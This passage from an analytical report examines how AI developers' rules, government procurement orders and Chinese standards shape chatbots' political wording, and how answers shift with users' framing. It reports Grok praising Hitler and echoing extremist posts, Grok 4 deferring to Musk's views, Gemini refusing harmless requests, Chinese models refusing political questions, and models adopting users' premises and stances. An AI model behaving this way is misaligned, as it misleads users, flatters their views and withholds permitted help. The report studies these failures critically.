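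"Where possible" is a sensible qualification, since some contested words have no neutral synonym. But the passage gives no advice for those cases.

OpenAI's 2025 rules tie fairness mainly to evidence and reliable sources, while Anthropic's constitution ties it to how people on different sides would see the answer. The two tests can favour different words. A model that follows reliable sources might drop "illegal immigrant" because the AP did. Anthropic's test should also rule out "undocumented migrant", and a model applying it might write "people living in the country without legal permission". Anthropic's test works better for choosing between rival labels, but some people will object to any accurate description. The word "rightly" in Anthropic's sentence presumably allows for that.

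Anthropic has also published some of the character traits it uses in training, written in Claude's voice, in a November 2025 post called *Measuring political bias in Claude*. In one, Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. In another, it prefers neutral political terms to loaded ones. In a third, it seeks "a balance between respect for traditional values and more progressive or egalitarian views".

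Other developers have published less about political wording. In its overview of the Gemini app, Google says Gemini should offer multiple perspectives on subjective topics unless the user requests a particular one. Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026, but it is mainly about keeping people in charge of AI, according to THE Journal's article that month, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control".

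Meta was unusually specific when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and that it wanted Llama to be able to articulate both sides. The system prompt it suggested to developers bans phrases that imply moral superiority, such as "it's unethical to", and tells the model not to refuse political requests. A list of banned phrases is easy to check, but a model could obey Meta's list and still write "death tax" throughout an answer.

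xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published system prompts for its chatbot Grok since May 2025. In July of that year, one version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. OpenAI's rule sends the model to reliable sources, and this one warns it against a group of sources that many people would consider reliable.

### Disputed words inside the rules

Several of these rules depend on words that the sides in a dispute would read differently.

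| Phrase | Whose rule | One reading | A rival reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Fundamental human rights violations" | OpenAI (2025) | Banning abortion violates women's rights | Abortion violates the rights of the unborn |
| "Reliable sources" | OpenAI (2025) | Major newspapers and universities | A mix of left and right, because those institutions lean left |
| "Moral consensus" | Anthropic | Agreement within the user's country | Agreement across countries and religions |
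| "Traditional values" | Anthropic | Faith, family and duty | Unequal treatment of women and gay people |
| "Politically incorrect" | xAI | True but unwelcome | Insulting to minorities |

Genocide and slavery are easy examples of human rights violations because almost nobody defends them. Abortion is harder because both sides say they are defending human rights. OpenAI lists euthanasia as a question on which the model should take no stance, although some opponents consider it a violation of the right to life. The examples therefore show the model where the boundary lies more clearly than the phrase "human rights violations" does.

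Anthropic probably included "traditional values" to make Claude fairer to conservatives. But the sentence contrasts traditional values with "egalitarian" views, which implies that conservatives care less about equality. Many conservatives would say that they support equal treatment under the law, and that progressives abandoned it when they endorsed racial preferences. A libertarian who favours open borders and low taxes fits neither description.

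Examples of good answers can contain the same problem. OpenAI's 2025 rules include a sample answer on whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. The case in favour mentions public services and says that some supporters believe higher taxes promote fairness. The case against lists only economic harms, such as less investment and money moving abroad. It leaves out the opponents' fairness argument, that people should keep what they have earned. The answer's last sentence mentions fairness as a general consideration, but the answer attributes a specific claim about fairness only to supporters. A model trained on this answer could learn to associate fairness with only one side of the tax debate.

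In another example, a user demands a yes or no on whether it would be acceptable to "misgender" one person to stop a nuclear war. The approved answer is "Yes". This is surely right, but replying "Yes" also means accepting the verb, which presupposes that a person's gender is the one they identify with. The user's demand left the model no room to discuss the word.

The October 2026 revision adds many examples, but Mowshowitz says the answers to a lot of them are too obvious to help with difficult cases.

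The word "unbiased" is difficult for a developer to use. In January 2025, OpenAI removed a statement that AI models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper on the American AI industry, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). A spokesperson said that the company was streamlining the paper and that other documents, including the Model Spec, still covered objectivity.

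Models also don't follow their developers' rules perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models from six companies. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's rules 84 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's 79 percent of the time, though GPT-4.1 did worse on the rule against political manipulation. For the main scores, each developer's own model judged the answers. A judge that has learned the same contested term as the model it is judging will probably pass that term as neutral. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are now old, but OpenAI concedes that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 rules either.

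### Google's image generator, February 2024

Google added image generation to its chatbot in February 2024, just before renaming the chatbot Gemini. Within three weeks, users were posting historically inaccurate pictures it had generated. A request for a German soldier in 1943 produced, among others, a Black man and an Asian woman in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for American senators of the 1800s produced Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. Users also reported that Gemini would draw a Black couple on request but refused to draw a white one.

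Google never published the instruction behind these pictures. Users posted text that they said Gemini had revealed, with an instruction to specify different genders and ethnicities whenever the user had left them out, so that all groups would be represented equally. This is weak evidence, because chatbots sometimes invent such text when people ask for their instructions. But the method was plausible. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, told the *Washington Post* that Google might be adding terms to requests, turning "portrait of a chef" into "portrait of a chef who is indigenous".

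OpenAI used a similar technique with its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Users exposed it by asking for pictures of a person holding a sign, without specifying its text. Some of the signs read "black" or "female", words the users had not typed.

If the leaked text was genuine, the important word in it was "equally". Equal representation can mean that every group appears equally often, or that each appears in proportion to its share of the population. In a historical picture, it might mean showing each group as often as it was really there. Any of these could be reasonable for a picture of someone walking a dog, but only the last gives an accurate picture of German soldiers in 1943.

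Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February 2024. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Someone who asks for a white veterinarian, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for, he wrote. Google began restoring pictures of people in August, first for paying users and with a new image model, Imagen 3.

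This explanation leaves the mechanism unclear, because "tuning" usually means further training but is also used loosely for changes to instructions, and Google may have done both. People also complained that week about Gemini's written answers. When asked whether Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to society, Gemini replied that it was impossible to say. An instruction about the people in pictures can't explain that answer, so at least some of Gemini's problems had another cause.

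### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok is a chatbot that also replies publicly to posts on the social network X, so its mistakes are unusually easy to see. In 2025, xAI blamed several of them on changes to Grok's instructions.

In February 2025, users found a line telling Grok to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. The cause is clearer than in the later cases because users could read the line, and its effect on the answers they were asking about was obvious.

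On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's salary. "White genocide" is a slogan that presents killings of white South Africans as a campaign to exterminate them, a claim the country's crime figures do not support. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the account's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not publish the instruction or name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require reviews of changes to them and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

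That promise let outsiders see part of what happened in July. On 6 July, xAI added a one-line instruction that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok's account on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people. That evening, xAI deleted posts and removed the line.

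Many news reports linked the posts to that line, and the timing suggests a connection. But on 12 July xAI attributed them to an update late on 7 July, which had activated old code containing other instructions for 16 hours. After removing lines one at a time and testing the results, it blamed three instructions: to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its other values and to repeat the hatred in the posts it was answering. The company removed the old code.

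xAI's account fits the timing better, since the "politically incorrect" line had been in the prompt for well over a day before the worst posts. It also explains why Grok echoed extremist users. Still, xAI did not publish its test results, and nobody outside the company could repeat them without the old code and the posts that Grok was reading. The "politically incorrect" line may have contributed even if it was not enough by itself.

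Both explanations involve the language of political correctness, which appeared in the old code and the new prompt. People use "politically incorrect" to describe both unwelcome facts and racist jokes, and a model learns both uses from its pretraining text. Telling it that claims must be well substantiated may not prevent it from adopting the tone of the jokes. This mechanism is a guess, but it fits xAI's finding about the line on offending people.

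Changes to Grok's instructions also coincided with shifts in its ordinary political answers. For a September 2025 article, the *New York Times* compared several versions of Grok on political survey questions. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. xAI changed several lines during this period, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

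A model can give biased answers even when no line in its system prompt is biased. In July 2025, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said to match the company's view. To fix this, xAI added another line to the system prompt, telling Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

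### Does training for harmlessness make a left lean inevitable?

Google's and xAI's failures came from specific choices that the companies could reverse. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that a more general left lean cannot be removed this way. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Hagendorff holds that these aims rest on values such as avoiding harm, including everyone, treating people fairly and respecting evidence. He argues that progressive morality shares these values, while right-wing ideologies often conflict with them. He concludes that a model successfully trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against the training goals.

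Whether a rule against harm favours one political side depends on how broadly the developer defines harm. A developer can define it narrowly, as help with violence, fraud, weapons or self-injury. A rule against explaining how to build a bomb has no obvious implication for how high taxes should be. A definition that includes offensive speech or unequal outcomes favours the left, but a developer could also broaden the definition in a conservative direction. Opponents of abortion think it harms a child, and supporters of strict border control often cite the victims of crime.

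"Fairness" is even more open to dispute. Gallie describes social justice in two ways, as reward for merit and as a decent life for all. If training favours answers that use only the second description, the model will probably favour redistribution. That preference would come from one side's definition of fairness rather than from fairness itself.

Hagendorff's case is stronger on which values developers choose to name. Graham, Haidt and Nosek found in a 2009 study that American liberals base their moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give loyalty, authority and purity similar weight. Rules that mention harm and fairness but not loyalty or purity could favour liberals even if every term has a narrow definition. Adding "traditional values" to the list, as Anthropic did, is one way to correct for this. But the finding only shows how a lean can arise, because a developer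 can restrict harmlessness to a few dangerous activities and tell the model to take no position on the rest.

Developers have the best case for leaving a political lean in place when it comes from honesty. If one party denies a well-supported finding, an honest model will disagree with that party about it. American conservatives dispute the human causes of climate change more often than liberals do, and Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned strongly left on climate change, though not on taxes. Evidence can also count against positions that are popular on the left. For example, most economists doubt that rent control has improved the supply of affordable housing. So an honest model can lean different ways on different subjects, and honesty can't settle questions that are mainly about values.

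In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado found that chatbots' policy recommendations for the European Union contained left-leaning proposals more than 80 percent of the time, while pretrained models stayed closer to the centre. Rozado also fine-tuned chatbots to take chosen positions on the political spectrum. This took only modest amounts of political text, according to PsyPost's *Large language models tend to express left-of-center political viewpoints*.

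These models show that developers can change a model's political lean, which Hagendorff doesn't deny. His claim is about models that are harmless and honest, so a right-leaning model counts against it only if it still passes tests for both. The pretrained models are even weaker counterexamples, because nobody has trained them to be harmless and their answers to political questions are often incoherent.

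Prompts that ask for neutrality are a better test of whether a model's political lean follows from harmlessness and honesty, since they don't require the model to lie or help anyone do harm. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many models gave more neutral answers, which more users trusted. If the lean followed from harmlessness and honesty, reducing it should have made the models less harmless or less honest. However, the study measured how users saw the answers, and a model can sound neutral but still be slanted in what it leaves out.

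Differences between models and languages also suggest that the lean is not inevitable. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* found a left lean in most chatbots, but its strength varied between systems. Communications of the ACM reports on a study that gave models the statements from Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that helps voters compare parties. The models were closer to left-wing parties in every experiment, but their leanings differed between German and English. If the lean came only from being harmless and honest, it should not depend on the language of the question. One of the researchers, Rettenberger, suggested a simpler explanation, that developers usually train models to be uncontroversial and right-wing views are often more contentious. If that is right, much of the lean comes from avoiding controversy, which developers can stop rewarding without making the model less honest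 or more dangerous.

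## What happens when governments define neutrality in contested terms?

Developers write their own rules about politics, but two governments now also decide what counts as an acceptable answer. The United States sets conditions for the models that federal agencies buy, and China requires companies to test their chatbots before the public can use them.

### The American order

President Donald Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models not to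 favour any party or slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, the usual name for programmes meant to bring more people from under-represented groups into workplaces and universities. The order, by contrast, defines DEI in AI to include suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often each race or sex appears in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

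Hardly any supporters of DEI would accept a definition of it as distorting facts. Stevenson's persuasive definitions usually apply a word of praise to something new, but this definition applies an opponent's word to things that almost everyone condemns.

The listed concepts also differ widely. Unconscious bias is a hypothesis in psychology, and researchers disagree about how well tests for it predict behaviour. Systemic racism is the claim that institutions can disadvantage a racial group even if nobody in them intends to, and evidence can support or undermine particular versions of it. "Transgenderism" is a contested term. People who reject the idea of gender identity use it to name a belief, while many transgender people object that it treats being transgender as a doctrine.

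The two principles can therefore conflict. Suppose a federal analyst asks a model whether employers treat Black applicants worse. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. Truth-seeking requires the model to report this. But the article is titled "Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers", and a vendor can't tell whether repeating the phrase "systemic discrimination" would count as promoting a dogma.

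All three of the order's examples are of models that erred in a progressive direction: Gemini's pictures of historical figures, a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and a model that would not "misgender" someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order doesn't mention that Grok had praised Hitler two weeks earlier.

The order is narrower than its title suggests. Its ban on encoding judgments covers only what developers do intentionally. A model that picked up "undocumented migrants" from a few annotators' reference answers would probably not break it, because nobody chose the term to make a political point. The order also instructs officials to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so a developer could arguably keep a political judgment in its rules as long as it published them. This is close to Walton's defence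 of persuasive definitions, which depends on the audience being able to see what the speaker is doing.

### From the order to a contract

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, had 120 days to write guidance. Its director issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025, about three weeks late. The memorandum restates both principles but drops the words "such as DEI" and does not mention the list of concepts.

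The memorandum mostly requires documentation. An agency must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For some uses, such as a chatbot for the public, the agency may also request the system prompt, the types of output that filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. It can also ask about training done outside the United States and any changes made to comply with another government's rules.

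Vought doesn't define "dogma", choose a test or set a pass mark. The memorandum applied to new purchases at once. Agencies should amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and before extending them at the latest. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to follow the memorandum there too. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

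The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, then spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft, brought DEI back as its only example of a dogma. It would also have let the government test models at any time for "unsolicited ideological content" and other things, using its own benchmarks, which it did not have to reveal. A vendor that lost its contract for violating the principles would have had to pay the reasonable cost of removing its system.

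GSA softened the June draft after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the changes, including removing the reference to DEI and giving vendors written notice and a chance to fix problems before GSA could end a contract. The government would also have to explain the basis for its decision. But it could still keep its benchmarks secret until it took action against a vendor, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

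| Document | Dogma it names | What it requires on neutrality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order, July 2025 | DEI | Contracts must require compliance with both principles |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | None | Agencies must collect documents from vendors |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Vendors must make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | None | Vendors must ensure that models follow both principles |
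| GSA final clause, October 2026 | None | Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. As Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), GSA cut most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. It also set a cap of 25 percent of the affected order's value on what a vendor would owe for removing a system. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can now suspend a model at any time. Vendors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in a model's answers.

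The clause no longer lists the principles, but it still lets agencies ask for documents and testing methods related to them. To find out what the principles are, a vendor has to go back to the executive order, which still names DEI.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow, so the text could change again. The Pentagon has meanwhile kept the original terms. In a memorandum of 20 October, it told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them template contract language to adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

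No agency appears to have ended a contract over ideological neutrality by early December 2026. Grok was the obvious candidate. In October 2025 the advocacy group Public Citizen (2025) complained to OMB that Grok violated the order. It cited testimony in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, acknowledged that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted the order. Public Citizen (2026) renewed the complaint in February 2026. Kratsios had also told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". But Hickok (2026) found in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the administration had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people.

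One case doesn't prove that officials enforce the principles selectively. Grok's contract dates from September 2025, before the memorandum, and xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for the worst posts. But Hickok, who runs a policy group that had joined the complaints, makes a stronger criticism of the memorandum itself. It leaves vendors to test their own models and sends them many of the complaints about biased answers, so an agency could easily miss a slanted model from any developer.

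### China's tests

China doesn't present its rules for generative AI as neutral. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued interim measures that require providers of generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures ban content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. They also ban content that many other countries restrict, such as terrorist propaganda. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, not to research or internal use.

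The Chinese Communist Party set out twelve core socialist values in 2012, including democracy, freedom, equality, the rule of law, patriotism and harmony. Many of the Party's critics would endorse most of these words but mean something else by them. The version of Llama that Waight and colleagues trained on scripted news had learned the official meaning of democracy, and its output described China as a democratic country.

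Two national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 turn the duty into procedures. GB/T 45654-2025 covers the security of generative AI services, and GB/T 45674-2025 covers data annotation. The "T" means a standard is recommended, not compulsory, but providers must register most public chatbots with the authorities and need to show that they have passed this kind of assessment. The security standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. Others include discrimination, commercial misconduct and inaccurate answers.

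| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Most of these figures first appeared in a technical document that the same standards committee issued in February 2024. Providers write the question banks themselves, with at least 2,000 general questions, at least 500 that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. They must also reject a source of training text if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

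The limit on refusals has the greatest effect on a model's wording. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups, and heroes and martyrs, so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. The chatbot has to describe the political system in terms that a reviewer will accept. If a user asks whether China is a democracy, "yes, a people's democracy" is safe, while an answer that calls the country an autocracy could count as harming its image. Training a model to pass these tests affects which words it uses as well as what it leaves out.

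The state's definitions also reach models directly through annotators. The 2023 measures require providers to write clear annotation rules, train their annotators and check samples of the work. The annotation standard distinguishes work that teaches a model to perform tasks from work that teaches it to avoid the listed risks. The 2024 document already required a reviewer to approve every item of the risk work, but only a sample of the task work. Training can turn even a slight preference among annotators into near-constant use of one term, and annotators who must apply an official definition will have a much stronger preference. This is deliberate capture, because the written rules require annotators to treat one side's description as correct.

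### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. The evaluation compared them with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The center reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

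The center is part of the Commerce Department. In its AI Action Plan, released the same day as the order on "woke AI", the Trump administration had told the department to check Chinese models for Party talking points and censorship. In the same plan, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risks. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as evidence that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

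None of this makes the finding wrong. It fits Waight and colleagues' evidence on Chinese training text, and many of the narratives contradict well-documented events. But American officials decided which statements were misleading, and they tested only for the Chinese government's narratives. A Chinese agency could run a similar test for the American government's narratives and would probably find more of them in American models than in Chinese ones. The ratio also doesn't show how common such answers were, since 4 percent against 1 percent gives the same ratio as 80 percent against 20 percent.

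### Who should decide what is neutral?

Supporters of the American order argue that the government shouldn't spend public money on slanted tools. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but, as a buyer, must not choose ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Trump put the case more strongly at the signing, saying, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

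The modest version of the argument is good. People of every party pay for federal services, and someone who asks an agency's chatbot about a benefit should not get a political opinion along with the answer. Governments routinely specify what they want to buy. Gemini's pictures had also shown that a developer could alter outputs for social reasons and get basic history wrong. Several critics accept the aim. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the news site FedScoop that the government should evaluate models for bias, but objected that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people".

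The main objection to the 2025 order is that it treats one side's vocabulary as neutral. Suppose a Democratic president banned federal models from promoting "dogmas such as Christian nationalism", and defined that dogma to include "concepts like traditional marriage, border security and colour-blindness". Conservatives would rightly object that the order had declared their views biased before anyone tested a model, which is what the 2025 order does to progressives' views. An order that banned partisan judgments without naming any would avoid this problem, and OMB and GSA moved towards that approach when they removed DEI from their texts.

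But removing the example leaves the rule vague. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other groups told GSA in August that its draft didn't explain how developers should achieve or measure "objectivity". According to EPIC (2026), they warned that officials could use undefined standards to press developers into changing models for political reasons. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal research institute, had predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) quotes a contractors' coalition saying that companies that only resell or operate a model generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality".

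The groups' worry about pressure on developers is plausible. A vendor that doesn't know which questions the government will ask, and could lose a contract over the answers, has good reason to go further than the rule requires. It might train a model to avoid the phrase "systemic racism" even when a user asks what sociologists mean by it. Since training a separate model for one customer is expensive, the change could affect all of the vendor's users. Vendors can reduce this risk by putting the government's preferences in a separate system prompt. Under the order's disclosure option, they can also explain a judgment instead of removing it.

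The law may also limit what the government can require. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy against prostitution in return for money to fight HIV, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. That case was about grants, and the government has more freedom when it buys a product for its own use. The order is therefore easier to defend legally if it affects only the model versions that agencies use.

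GSA's final wording satisfied many of its critics. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when GSA removed the term "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause. But in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly. Any short definition seems likely to carry this risk, because "objectivity" is also a word that both sides claim.

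China's standards give providers numbers, risk categories and pass marks, so a Chinese company knows much better what to test than an American vendor does. But people who disagree with the official meaning of "democracy" can't challenge it through those tests, while an American vendor can at least complain in public, as more than 75 commenters did over the summer. The standards don't prevent over-compliance either. A provider that writes its own list of forbidden questions is safer with a long one, until the chatbot starts refusing questions it has to answer.

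### Did either system change what models write?

No published evidence shows that the American order changed a model's answers. Several changes that people associate with it came earlier, including OpenAI's edit to its policy paper, Meta's effort to reduce Llama's left lean and xAI's "politically incorrect" line for Grok. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in October and November 2025, after the order but before the memorandum. They may have been preparing for federal contracts, but they also had millions of conservative users to consider. Anthropic's test used pairs of opposing political prompts, and it may even have influenced OMB, which gave prompt pairs as its example of a bias test a month later.

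A better test would ask models from before and after July 2025 the same questions, and compare companies that sell to federal agencies with those that don't. Djourelova used a similar design to study the AP's ban on "illegal immigrant". Even then, the order's effect would be hard to separate from that of general political pressure on technology companies, because the order came so soon after Trump's return to office.

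The evidence that China's system affects answers is much stronger, especially for refusals. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Pan and Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 percent. Chinese models were also more restrictive than foreign ones when the questions were in English. Censored training text can't easily explain the refusals, because a model that had only absorbed official narratives would be more likely to repeat them than to refuse.

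DeepSeek's own products provide more direct evidence. In January 2025 *Wired* reported that the company's app would sometimes begin an answer on a sensitive subject, then delete it and offer to talk about something else. A filter outside the model caused this. People who downloaded R1 and ran it without the app still got refusals and official talking points, so some of the restrictions were in the model too. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions on some 300 censored topics, using about 40,000 prompts. Developers had probably added the restrictions deliberately, most likely because of the duty to uphold core socialist values.

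Slanted answers are harder to trace to the rules. Waight and colleagues produced them by training on state-coordinated news alone, so a Chinese model might well describe the political system in official terms even if no regulator tested it. There is also no useful earlier period for comparison, because most Chinese chatbots opened to the public only after the 2023 measures took effect. The 2025 standards are even harder to assess. Answers from the three models that the American center tested can't be used to measure what those standards changed, because DeepSeek released all three before the standards took effect.

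## Do answers repeat the political wording of the question and of web sources?

Training data and written rules shape a model before anyone uses it, but its answers also depend on the text it receives with each question. That text includes what the user types and the web pages that many chatbots look up before answering. The model predicts each next word partly from the words already in its input, so even a model trained on perfectly balanced text could write "death tax" because the user had just written it.

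### Words, premises and stances

The question "How much do illegal immigrants push down American wages?" contains a contested term, "illegal immigrants", and assumes that these people push wages down. It also suggests that the user wants stricter immigration rules. A model can repeat the term, accept the premise, or side with the user's apparent view without doing the other two.

| What the model takes from the user | Example answer |
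| --- | --- |
| The words | "Most studies find that illegal immigrants have little effect on average wages." |
| The premise | "People living here without legal permission push wages down by accepting lower pay." |
| The stance | "The evidence on wages is mixed, but the government should deport more people who are here without permission." |

Repeating the user's term does less harm than accepting a false premise or adopting the user's stance. People reuse each other's words in ordinary conversation, and someone who wrote "illegal immigrants" may take a different phrase as a rebuke. But supporters and opponents of immigration then read the same facts in their own side's vocabulary. If the model accepts a false premise, it misinforms the user whatever words it uses. If it adopts the user's stance, users on opposite sides will each conclude that a well-informed source agrees with them.

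### The POLI-SHIFT experiment

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built a dataset called POLI-SHIFT to measure how much a model's stance changes with the politics of the question. They tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Seven of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and three are closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

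One treatment swapped contested terms. One version of a British question asked about military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other asked about assistance to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation". Another treatment built a loaded premise into the question, for example by asking how immigration takes jobs from American workers. The third left an ordinary survey question unchanged but added a short biography before it, giving the user's race, gender, age, education and political ideology.

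They scored every answer on a five-point scale, with higher scores for what they called the "pro" side of each topic, such as support for aid to Ukraine. For the terms and premises, models either chose an option from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or wrote up to 50 words. Three of the ten models graded the written answers, including their own, and each written answer's score was the median of the three grades.

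Swapping the terms moved the average answer by 0.74 points, and swapping the premises moved it by 1.14. One point is the distance between a neutral answer and "agree". These averages hide large differences between formats and between types of model, which the separate results for each model show:

| Treatment and models | Multiple choice | Free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped terms, open-weight | 1.10 | 0.66 |
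| Swapped terms, closed | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Loaded premises, open-weight | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| Loaded premises, closed | 0.66 | 1.22 |

Every model moved towards the side whose terms the question used, in both formats. But most people use closed models and get their answers as text, and there the shift was only about 0.3 points. The shift could be different in the companies' best models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are small, cheap versions, and the researchers ran all three closed models with reasoning turned off.

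The premise results are harder to interpret. In the multiple-choice format, the opposing premises were separate statements, such as "Immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers" and a claim that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits. Someone can consistently agree with both. The researchers reversed the score for the anti-side statement, so if *a* is the model's agreement with the pro-side statement and *b* its agreement with the anti-side one, the measured shift is

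a − (6 − b) = a + b − 6

The shift is positive whenever the model's average agreement is above the midpoint of 3. A model that tends to agree with any statement will therefore seem to follow the user's premises, while one that strongly agrees with one side and strongly disagrees with the other gets a shift of zero. The open-weight models averaged 4.29 for pro-side statements and 2.47 for anti-side ones, which gives the shift of 0.76 in the table. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that this contrast can't establish a change in policy preference.

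The free-text premise shifts are larger and more meaningful, but they have a similar problem. If a user asks how immigration takes jobs from American workers and the model explains how, a grader will probably score the answer as anti-immigration. Accepting the disputed premise is a real fault, but the model's position on how many immigrants the country should admit may not have changed.

### How often does a term reverse the answer?

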